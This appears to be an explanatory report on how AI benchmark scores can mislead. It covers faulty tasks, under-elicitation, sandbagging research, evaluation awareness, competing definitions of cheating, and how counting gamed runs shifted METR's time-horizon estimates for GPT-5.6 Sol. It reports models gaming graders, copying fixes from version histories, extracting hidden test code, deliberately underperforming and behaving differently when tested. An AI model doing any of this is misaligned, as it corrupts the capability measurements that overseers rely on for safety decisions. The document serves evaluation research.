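In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks, as a replacement. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. After AI agents investigated these, a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In a separate review with five engineers per task, the total was 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all the public tasks are broken, although the tasks that the filter didn't flag could have faults too.

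The best score on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests would pass an incomplete fix. That leaves about 25% with faults that should make a correct solution fail or force the model to guess what the tests check for. If no model could pass those tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be about 75%. A model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a fifth of those tasks.

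It may have done so by guessing well, since some of the tasks are probably unfair rather than impossible. It may also have remembered the original code or found it during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

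The suspicion also depends on the audit being right. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which describes one person's audit of the full set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. If 15% are unsolvable, the highest honest score is 85%, so a score of 80.3% is not suspicious in itself.

OpenAI has a stake in these audits because its models compete on both benchmarks. It chose which SWE-bench Verified problems to audit from those its own model had failed, so any fault it found would tend to excuse the model. But it also reported that GPT-5.2 had probably trained on some of the problems, and it publicly reversed its advice about SWE-bench Pro. Outsiders can check individual faults in the examples it published, and the independent audit also found a serious problem. The faults are therefore probably real, though outsiders have more reason to doubt the exact percentages.

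### FrontierMath

Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath instead of abandoning it. In *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) estimated when the benchmark came out that about 1 in 20 problems had errors, based on second reviews of a random sample. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page, it corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338.

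The early estimate was probably so low because a typical problem takes a specialist hours, so a quick second review can easily miss a subtle mistake. The later review had help from AI. OpenAI similarly says of its own audits that better models have made benchmark faults easier to find.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models on the corrected version, while the ranking of models stayed similar. The formula for $S$ predicts this pattern if few models matched the faulty answers. Comparisons between models on the old version were therefore mostly sound, but claims based on its scores understated how much of this mathematics AI could do.

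The old errors in the answer key could also have revealed a leak. The designers had chosen answers that a model would have less than a 1% chance of guessing, so a model that gave many of the key's wrong answers would probably have seen the key.

### Under-elicited and refused

A low score is under-elicited if the model could have done better with different prompts or tools, more attempts or a larger computing budget. Brand and Denain report that a version of DeepSeek's R1 model scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with their tools, whereas DeepSeek reported 57.6% with another harness. They found that some models often couldn't operate the tools at all, so they failed tasks however well they could program. Scores improved significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its harness and token limits in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

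The best evidence for this label is that the same model scores higher on the same items in a setup that doesn't supply the answers. DeepSeek's figure is suggestive, but it comes from the developer. Some harnesses also generate several solutions and submit the best one, so their scores show what a model can do in several attempts rather than one.

A low score can therefore show only that a model didn't succeed under particular conditions. Readers often can't judge how favourable those conditions were, because only 13% of the documents that Angulo and colleagues examined reported an elicitation budget.

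A model may also score badly because it refuses to answer. Suppose it refuses 70 of 100 questions about dangerous chemistry and gets 24 of the other 30 right. Its score is 24%, but it could have scored anywhere from 24% to 94% if it had tried them all. Its 80% score on the questions it answered isn't a fair estimate either, since it may have refused the hardest ones.

Explicit refusals are easy to find in the transcripts, and evaluators should count them separately from wrong answers, because a model that refuses a request may still be able to fulfil it. To support a claim about ability, evaluators need a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

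### Why low scores matter in tests for danger

A developer whose model does badly on an ordinary benchmark has a strong incentive to try a better harness. But a low score on a test for dangerous capabilities benefits the developer, who may need fewer safeguards and can release the model sooner. The developer therefore has less incentive to find out whether the score is too low.

The consequences are also worse. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers could release a dangerous model with too few safeguards because a test underestimated its abilities. The paper focuses on sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do.

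*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites earlier work showing that leading models can underperform on dangerous-capability tests while keeping their general performance, so good scores on other benchmarks are little reassurance that a model was trying on these tests. The cause may be a dishonest developer, who could train the model to fail. Taylor and colleagues warn that training a model not to refuse might teach it to underperform quietly instead.

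### Evidence of sandbagging

To call a score sandbagged, an evaluator has to show that the model could have done better and that it held back deliberately. A better result on a second run doesn't prove that it held back deliberately, because poor elicitation on the first run could also explain the difference.

Taylor and colleagues tested how well evaluators can distinguish models that underperform deliberately from honest ones. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. To show that they had the ability, these two had to score at least 10 points higher on at least one test when given the password. The other three models were honest, but the team gave some of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators.

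A second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which are programs meant to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly labelling all three honest ones as sandbagging.

In the next phase, the investigators could also train the models. Training on a single worked example of a correct answer from the same test restored the sandbagging models' full performance. Training on examples from tests on which a model wasn't sandbagging didn't work, nor did training it not to refuse. The investigators caught the model they had missed before, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Training also raised some honest models' scores, so a higher score didn't prove sandbagging.

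This matters less than it may seem for a decision about safeguards, because the evaluator mainly needs to know what the model can do, and the training revealed that whether or not she could explain the earlier score. But the method may work less well outside the experiment. Taylor and colleagues caution that models with a password may be easier to unlock than models that underperform without having been deliberately trained to. Their experiment also had only one team of investigators and a small number of models.

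Probes might eventually provide more direct evidence. Taylor and colleagues found them more promising than transcripts, although quirks in the honest models caused false alarms. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites research in which the probes' results varied between models and generalised poorly to other kinds of deception.

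Another approach comes from psychological tests for faked memory loss. Someone who guesses on 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right. Someone who gets only 10 right has probably recognised many of the correct answers and avoided them. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that small language models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions regardless of where the correct answer was, instead of avoiding it.

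A score far below chance can also have an innocent explanation. Epoch AI notes that a model can do worse than guessing because it writes its answers in the wrong format. A faulty answer key has the same effect, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. An evaluator should rule out both before suspecting the model.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) distinguishes this ability from the tendency to consider whether a situation is a test and act on the conclusion. It cites an earlier study of 1,000 transcripts and nine leading models, in which the best AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks (guessing gives 0.5).

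A score isn't invalid just because the model recognised the test. Students know when they are sitting an exam, and most of them try harder. To show that awareness lowered a score, an evaluator would need to find that the model does worse on the same tasks when it believes they are a test. She can't make that comparison if the model always recognises the test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that recognition may be unavoidable for some high-stakes tasks, because developers probably don't yet use models for them.

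It is also hard to tell whether a model has recognised a test. AISI counts how often models mention a test unprompted, though a model may notice one without mentioning it. Separately, AISI asks models to tell tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures across 37 open models and found a significant correlation for only one of 15 pairs of measures. A model that seems unaware by one measure could therefore seem aware by another.

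*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model's output so often stated that it was in a test. The evaluator wanted to know how the model would behave in real use, and a model can easily behave better when the situation looks like a test. There is less reason to discard the results of a test of dangerous capabilities, because any task the model completed properly still shows what it can do. The evaluator can report the score as a minimum, along with the evidence that the model recognised the test.

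## Where legitimate success ends

An evaluator needs some idea of what a fair pass would have been before calling a pass illegitimate. AISI, CAISI and METR have each published a definition of cheating. The definitions sound similar, but the same run can count as cheating under one and not under another.

### The criteria in use

Under AISI's definition, a model cheats if it breaks a rule or leaves the task's scope to take a shortcut. An unintended shortcut isn't cheating if it is within the task's scope and no rule forbids it.

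Under Hamin and Edelman's definition, which CAISI uses, a model cheats when it exploits a gap in the task's design in a way that undermines the measurement's validity. A model can therefore cheat without breaking any stated rule.

METR combined the two approaches when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counted a model as cheating if the model improved its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallowed. In one example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

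CAISI also considers realism when it writes the rules for a test, though realism isn't part of its definition of cheating. It warns that if the rules forbid strategies a human specialist would normally use, the score may not show what the model could do in a realistic setting.

### Where they disagree

The criteria give different results when a rule is missing. The models that crashed CVE-Bench servers with generic attacks were attacking their assigned targets, and CAISI's old instructions didn't require them to use the specified flaw. They didn't cheat on a literal reading of AISI's definition, but they did under Hamin and Edelman's, because passing this way was no evidence that they could exploit the flaw. METR's verdict would depend on whether a grader that checks only for a crashed server counts as a bug.

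The same instructions also told agents to use only the information and files provided, a rule that had little to do with the ability being tested. If an agent downloaded the server software's source code anyway and worked out an attack by reading it, METR's definition would count this as cheating because the strategy was disallowed. AISI's would too if downloading the code counts as a shortcut. Hamin and Edelman's definition would not, because studying code is part of learning to exploit a flaw.

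A solution that nobody foresaw is harder to judge. An agent might break into a practice system through a second flaw that the puzzle's author never noticed. This is within the task's scope and breaks no rule, so AISI's definition allows it. Under Hamin and Edelman's definition, it counts if the test is meant to measure the ability to find and exploit flaws in general, which the agent has shown, perhaps more impressively than the author intended, but not if the test is meant to measure skill with one particular kind of flaw. METR's definition is hard to apply because exploiting bugs is the task, so someone has to decide whether the second flaw belongs to the practice system or to the test environment.

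A scoring rule can also limit the effect of such a solution without anyone having to classify it. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that scores a model by how few actions it needs compared with people. If the human baseline for a level is 20 actions and a model finds an exploit that takes 2, the model is ten times as efficient. The benchmark caps this ratio at 1.15, so one exploit can't dominate the score for the whole game. But the model still gets full credit for the level, so a game with exploits on every level would produce a misleading score.

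### Drawing the line on CVE-Bench

CAISI's rewritten rules for CVE-Bench let an agent inspect the source code but not look up analyses of the flaw or ready-made attacks. An agent that crashes the server without using that flaw also fails. Realism explains the access to source code but not the other two rules, because a real attacker would probably start by looking for a published attack, and one who only wanted to take a server offline wouldn't care which method worked.

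The three rules make sense together if the test is meant to measure whether a model can turn a description of a flaw into a working attack. Reading the source code is part of that work, but a model that copies a published attack or crashes the server by other means hasn't done it. Realism can therefore help an evaluator see which resources are normal for a job, but she also has to ask whether a model that uses them still has to demonstrate the skill being tested.

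Writing the rules down also makes the definitions agree more often. Once the instructions say that a generic attack counts as a failure, a model that uses one to get a pass is cheating under all three definitions. CAISI recommends stating every rule that evaluators intend to enforce and no others, partly because models may interpret unclear rules differently. Under the old rules, a cautious model might have left the source code alone while another downloaded it, so the difference between their scores would have partly measured caution.

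Even the new rules leave some cases open. A later version of the software may show how its developers fixed the flaw, and so reveal where it was. An agent that downloads this version is inspecting source code, which the rules allow, but it is also getting more information about the flaw, which they forbid.

### Search, guesses and theorems

Whether a web search is legitimate depends on what the model finds. On SWE-bench Verified, reading the documentation is valid, and it is also realistic because programmers do it routinely. Looking up a later version of the code that already contains the fix is invalid, and it is also unrealistic because a programmer working on a new bug has no such version to consult.

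Evaluators may also forbid web search for reasons unrelated to fairness. ARC Prize keeps it off partly because it could leak private test items to the web. A model that got round this restriction to read a general article would have broken a rule without necessarily gaining improper help. If a benchmark's documentation doesn't say whether to allow web access, evaluators may unknowingly make different choices. CAISI had to read others' published transcripts to learn that they were running SWE-bench Verified offline.

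Guessing is a normal part of a multiple-choice test. If a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the items and guesses among four options on the rest, its expected score is

$$S = k + \frac{1-k}{4}.$$

A model that knows 60% of the answers should therefore score about 70%. The score is legitimate, but it doesn't support the claim that the model knows 70% of the answers.

Real attackers do guess passwords to get into systems, but guessing the flag in a hacking puzzle doesn't give access to a system. AISI's definition would allow the guess if no rule forbade it, while Hamin and Edelman's would count it as cheating.

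Designers can make lucky passes rare enough not to matter. For ARC-AGI-3, they limited random play to one success in 10,000 tries at a level. They accept that random play may sometimes succeed on a game's easy opening level, which counts for a fifteenth of the score in a five-level game.

Recalling a theorem is usually legitimate. Suppose an item asks for the remainder when $2^{100}$ is divided by 101. By Fermat's little theorem, if $p$ is prime and doesn't divide $a$, then $a^{p-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $p$. Since 101 is prime and doesn't divide 2, the answer is 1. A model that recalls the theorem can answer at once, and knowing theorems is part of being good at number theory.

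Now suppose the item asks for a proof of the theorem, and the developer claims her model can discover proofs. If the model recites a textbook proof, its answer isn't evidence of discovery, even though the model broke no rule and exploited no bug.

The table applies each criterion to seven cases. The organisations haven't ruled on most of these cases, so the entries are interpretations of the definitions.

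| What the model did | Rules (AISI) | Validity (Hamin and Edelman) | Bugs and rules (METR) | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed the server when no rule forbade it | Allowed | Cheating | Depends on what counts as a bug | Realistic |
| Read source code despite a ban | Cheating, if it is a shortcut | Allowed | Cheating | Realistic |
| Used a flaw the author had missed | Allowed | Depends on the ability tested | Unclear | Realistic |
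| Copied an online walkthrough when no rule forbade it | Allowed | Cheating | Unclear | Unrealistic for a new target |
| Guessed a flag when no rule forbade it | Allowed | Cheating | Unclear | Unrealistic |
| Used a known theorem | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Realistic |
| Kept its own reasoning between moves | Allowed | Depends on the ability tested | Allowed | Realistic |

### One model, two harnesses

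The case of a model keeping its own reasoning comes from a dispute over ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark's games come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score on each level it completes is the square of its efficiency relative to people. A model that needs 20 actions where the human baseline is 10 therefore gets 25% for that level.

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a set of games it keeps off the public web, using two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table shows some of the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

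| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores without and with the adapter, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of reasoning effort. The adapter added 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

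OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) makes the case for counting the higher score. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done badly with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history became too long. As a result, the model had to work out the game again at each move. Preserving its reasoning and summarising old messages raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that these settings match how it trains its models and how people use them. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion, but ARC Prize also found a large effect in its own test of Astra.

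ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it allows direct comparison between companies, and because ARC Prize believes that a future system with human-level general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It now publishes both results and labels the harness used for each. The Standard score shows how models compare through a common interface, and the other shows how well a model performs with the support its provider built for it.

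The adapter is not clearly cheating under any of the criteria. ARC Prize ran it openly, and customers can use the same functions. The games are meant to test exploration, learning how an environment works, choosing goals and planning, and the adapter gives the model no information about any of the games. The people who set the human baseline could also remember their earlier thoughts. It therefore seems more accurate to say that the Standard harness understates Astra's ability than that the adapter inflates its score. Deciding what to remember is arguably part of intelligence, and the adapter does some of this for the model, which would be a good objection if the claim were about how well a model manages its own memory.

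A harness can also contain strategies that its human designers worked out. *ARC-AGI-3* describes harnesses that researchers built with three public games in mind. One of these harnesses raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game, but left it at 0% on another. By contrast, the adapter helped Astra on a set of 55 non-public games. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) recommends checking whether improvements to a harness carry over to other tasks and models, which is a good way to distinguish general support from a strategy written for the test.

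According to the website Noqta, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, rejects harnesses made specifically to solve it but accepts general settings available to every customer. The distinction is useful, but availability alone doesn't show that a setting helps with anything else, because a company could develop it for the benchmark and then offer it to everyone.

Most of the confusion over Astra's result came from comparing scores obtained with different harnesses. In its launch announcement, OpenAI presented Astra's 99.9% as reaching the benchmark's ceiling. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that this figure circulated widely beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, including in TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still a large improvement. Neither run was improper,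 but comparing 99.9% with 7.8% credited the model with a gain that came partly from the change of harness.

### The lookup-table argument

Philosophers were arguing about whether it matters how a system reaches its answers long before language models existed. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), criticised a definition of intelligence based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. His argument has five steps:

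1. Suppose that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever someone types.
2. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. In principle, programmers could list all the ones in which one side's replies are sensible.
3. A simple machine could search this list for the conversation so far and type the next line. It would then have the capacity to reply sensibly to anything.
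4. This machine isn't intelligent, because its programmers thought of all its replies.
5. The capacity to reply sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence. It also matters how a system produces its replies.

To support the fourth step, Block describes a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He plays brilliantly, but his moves are no evidence that he is good at chess. In much the same way, an agent that copies a published solution gives no evidence that it can solve the problem itself.

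Block allows that Martians might process information very differently from people and still be intelligent. His argument rules out only some ways of producing answers, so it doesn't justify dismissing a score just because the model's method is strange.

It also doesn't imply that a machine's success always belongs to whoever built it. Block says that if people gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, the resulting intelligence would be the machine's own. By this distinction, if a researcher writes a strategy for a game into the harness, the researcher solved that part of the problem. In another of ARC Prize's tests, Astra wrote its own software for each game, including a program for navigating a maze. Astra deserves the credit for that software, although ARC Prize cautions that the people it tested had no such tools.

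Block's machine would be too large to build. By his rough estimate, an hour's conversation would require about $10^{1500}$ entries, more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that he is attacking a definition, and a counterexample to a definition only has to be logically possible. For a benchmark, the table would be small enough to build, since a table of answers to GSM8K needs only 1,319 entries.

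*On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) disputes the fourth step. If scientists had a working computer model of a human mind, an automatic process could convert it into a table of responses without anyone having to think of the replies. McDermott argues that the table would be an optimised version of the original program, and that anyone who considered the program intelligent should say the same of the table. This is a serious objection to Block's claim that the intelligence must be the programmers'. But someone could still answer that the thinking happened in the original program and that the table only stores its results.

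*Behaviorism and psychologism* agrees that the machine isn't intelligent but disputes the final step, arguing that the reason is its linguistic behaviour, not how it processes information.

Evaluators don't have to settle this debate or accept Block's theory of intelligence to care how a model reached its answers, because the method affects how well the model will do on other items. A table of GSM8K answers would fail on most new problems, but new questions wouldn't expose Block's machine, since it can handle any conversation that fits into the hour.

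### Skill bought with training data

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, gives an argument that applies more directly to benchmarks:

1. A system's skill at a task can come from knowledge its designers built in, from training data, or from a general ability to learn.
2. With enough built-in knowledge or data, designers can make a system as skilled as they like at one task without making it any better at unfamiliar ones.
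3. Skill at a task that the developers knew about in advance therefore doesn't show general ability.
4. A test of general ability has to take account of built-in knowledge and training, and use tasks the developers didn't prepare for.

As an example of the second step, Chollet imagines a program that stores a good action for every situation it has encountered in a video game. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored situation and repeats its action. With enough examples it could master the game, but it would be no better at learning anything else.

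He also points to OpenAI Five, a program that trained on 45,000 years' worth of Dota 2 games and beat top human players. When the public got access to it, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

Chess skill is evidence of general ability in people, because nobody is born knowing chess. Chollet uses this to answer the complaint that critics move the goalposts whenever a machine masters something. People expect a good human chess player to be intelligent, but they can't assume the same of a machine that acquired the skill in a different way.

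*ARC-AGI-3* suggests that developers have, perhaps unintentionally, trained models on puzzles like those in the two earlier ARC benchmarks. A developer can have a model generate millions of such puzzles, solve them and check the answers automatically, then train it on the successful reasoning. In support, the paper reports that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. This is good evidence that the model had seen the format, but it doesn't show how much of its score came from practice.

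Some critics doubt Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts this efficiency as one sign of intelligence but questions whether intelligence consists of nothing else. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC-style tests may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle, though it also says that performance-based definitions may be so loose that existing systems trivially satisfy them. These objections concern how to measure general intelligence and don't challenge the point that training data can raise skill at one task without improving much else.

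A more practical reply is that users need performance, however a model acquired it. Chollet agrees for cases where the specified task is the whole goal. Someone who wants a strong chess program has no reason to care whether it could learn another game.

But this reply excuses fewer shortcuts than it seems to. A company that buys a coding agent wants it to fix bugs that nobody has fixed yet. An agent that passed its test by copying fixes from later versions of the software won't be able to do that at work. A user who cares only about performance therefore still has a reason to ask how the model passed. But she has little reason to object to a provider's context management, because she can use it too. She can also accept skill gained through huge amounts of practice, provided her tasks are similar enough to what the model practised.

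### Legitimate for which claim?

Angulo and colleagues write that prior access to an answer becomes contamination when the system reaches its score "by a route other than the capability claimed". If the same criterion applies to legitimacy in general, a single run could be legitimate evidence for one claim but not for another.

If an agent with web access solves a hacking puzzle by following a published walkthrough, the result is evidence that it can find and follow instructions for breaking into a system. That ability may matter to someone whose systems have well-documented flaws, but the result doesn't support a claim that the agent can find flaws for itself.

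Astra's 99.9% supports the claim that Astra, with OpenAI's context management, can solve nearly all of these unfamiliar games efficiently, but not that it would do as well through a minimal interface. Neither score shows that Astra has human-level general intelligence, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that it does. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

Judging legitimacy relative to a claim could make it too easy to achieve, because every run supports some claim. The agent that crashed the server did show that it could crash a server. Similarly, a developer whose score turns out to be contaminated could say that she only claimed a high score on that benchmark. That claim is true, but it tells a buyer almost nothing, and the defence works only if she doesn't also use the score to suggest that her model is good at mathematics.

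A bigger practical problem is that people often repeat scores without the claims they support. Labelling the harness helps only if people repeat the label with the number, and many didn't with Astra. A benchmark's name can also suggest a much broader claim than its designers intended. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models write their own harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 and revise them twice after playing five games. The gains on those games overstated the improvement on games held out from development. A gain on the five games would accurately describe progress on them, but a reader who saw it labelled only "ARC-AGI-3" would probably expect the same gain on other games.

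Some conduct is also unacceptable whatever claim the result is meant to support. An agent that breaks into an outside company's computers during a test gives strong evidence that it can break into computers, but the evaluator still shouldn't call the run legitimate. She has to decide separately whether the agent was allowed to act as it did and whether its success supports the claim. AISI's definition helps mainly with the first decision, and Hamin and Edelman's with the second. For the agent that read source code despite CAISI's old rule, she could record the violation and still count its pass as evidence that it can exploit the flaw.

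## What happens to a score once a label is applied

An evaluator who decides that a model gamed some of its runs can count those runs as failures, count them as successes or leave them out of the score. For one leading model in 2026, this choice changed the result by a factor of more than 20.

### Three ways to count a gamed run

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks. It passes 50 honestly, fails 30 honestly and passes the other 20 by gaming the grader.

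| Gamed runs count as | Calculation | Score | Assumed honest pass rate on the 20 gamed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 50 out of 100 | 50% | 0% |
| Nothing (discarded) | 50 out of 80 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Successes | 70 out of 100 | 70% | 100% |

The last column matters because the evaluator usually wants to know what the model can do honestly. If it would have passed a share $a$ of the 20 tasks without gaming them, its honest score is

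$$\frac{50 + 20a}{100}.$$

Counting the runs as failures assumes the model games only the tasks it can't do. Counting them as successes assumes it could have done all of those tasks without gaming them. Discarding the runs assumes it would have done as well on those tasks as on the other 80.

Discarding gamed tasks can bias the score, just as dropping contaminated items from a benchmark can, because the removed tasks may be harder or easier than the rest. A model that games tasks only when it is stuck will mostly game hard ones, so 62.5% would be too high. The figure would be too low if the model takes any shortcut it finds and so games tasks it could easily have done.

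The second pattern seems to fit the hacking puzzles that Kouremetis and colleagues ran with and without a rule against cheating. For the runs without the rule, the three treatments would give scores of 26%, 31% and 42%. With the rule, the models passed 36% honestly, which matches none of those scores. On these rough figures, the models could have solved about two thirds of the puzzles they had passed by cheating without doing so, but they passed only 31% of the rest.

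Counting gamed runs as failures needs no assumption if the claim is about conduct as well as ability. The 50% is then how often the model will do such a task properly if it behaves as it did in the test.

Discarding runs can also change the test. Evaluators often run each task several times. If a model games every attempt at the hardest tasks, discarding those attempts removes the tasks, and the score is then based on an easier test.

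### What a time horizon measures

METR reports its results as a 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it expects a model to succeed half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

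METR first estimates how long each task takes a person, mostly by paying professionals to do it. It then has the model attempt the tasks, and fits a curve to the results. If $t$ is the time a person needs and $H$ is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = H$, the probability is one half.

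To locate that point, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how finding tasks the model couldn't do became a problem with Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest in the suite. METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

### When the choice hardly matters

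METR normally counts cheating as failure. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, a monitor based on another model flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating. People reviewed these runs and METR marked 14 of them as failures, which reduced the model's estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

Counting the 14 runs as successes would have made the horizon about 38% longer. That is less than the usual uncertainty in these measurements, which METR (2026) estimates at about a factor of two in each direction, or more for newer models.

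Labelling tasks as faulty had a similar effect. When METR left out seven tasks that seemed faulty, its estimate of the horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. When the cheating was also counted as success, the estimate was about 5 hours 15 minutes. METR thought even this was far from concerning, so it could defend its conclusion without deciding how to treat the faulty tasks or the cheating.

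### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR couldn't do the same in June 2026, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in all three ways.

| Cheating counts as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
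|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the first figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. That figure would also put Sol behind Claude Mythos Preview, which METR had placed at 16 hours or more. The last figure would put Sol far ahead of both. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

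METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The highest is far above about 16 hours, the limit of the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative about the model. The 11.3-hour figure follows METR's standard method and is within the trusted range, but it depends heavily on which runs METR identified as cheating and on treating them all as failures.

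The confidence intervals mostly reflect which tasks happen to be in the suite. They are calculated with the labels held fixed, so they leave out this last source of doubt. The interval for the first treatment, 5 to 40 hours, contains neither of the other two estimates.

The results are so far apart partly because the suite has few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the suite's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, so relabelling the runs on one of them can change the success rate at that length by 20 percentage points. The curve then magnifies the change. With $\beta = 1$, a model that passes 40% of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of about 11 hours. At 80% the horizon is 64 hours, and at 95% it is 304 hours.

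Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that a November update to METR's suite added tasks that would take people far longer. This should make long horizons easier to estimate, but it doesn't settle how to count a gamed run.

### What METR still concluded

METR nevertheless judged that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based these judgments on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

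Both kinds of evidence have weaknesses. The scores came from the developer, and a model that cheated on METR's tasks may have cheated on other benchmarks too. The trend is a good reason to expect an ordinary improvement, but it can't reveal an unusual one, which pre-release tests are largely meant to catch. The conclusion is still plausible, because METR didn't need a precise time horizon to judge whether the model fell well short of automating a whole field of research.

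OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and changed none of METR's conclusions. It adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, so the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported similar incidents, since this suggests that OpenAI would notice more dangerous tendencies as well. METR says it could become more worried if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because the model might have learned to hide it.

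### Would two people apply the same label?

A label can change a score this much only if somebody decides it applies. METR's monitor flagged 27 runs in 2025, and people confirmed about half of them. Multiple reviewers check such runs, but METR's account doesn't include how often they disagree.

Angulo and colleagues measured agreement on a related task. Their coders read published documents and judged what each one disclosed about its precautions, rather than whether runs were contaminated. The sample had 41 documents: 12 system cards (developers' reports on their own models), 20 benchmark papers and 9 reports by outside evaluators. The researchers publicly registered their hypotheses and methods before coding began, so they couldn't adjust them to suit the results.

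Two coders who had not helped design the categories worked independently, using the same manual. For each document, they took the first capability score in the main text and looked for eight pieces of information about it. Five concerned precautions against the five types of contamination: direct, derivative, temporal, distributional and acquired. The other three were scores for subgroups of items, the elicitation budget, and whether anyone could generate new items of the same kind. The coders recorded each piece of information as fully reported, partly reported, absent or not applicable.

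Two people can agree often by chance, especially if one answer is much more common than the others. The usual correction is a statistic called kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

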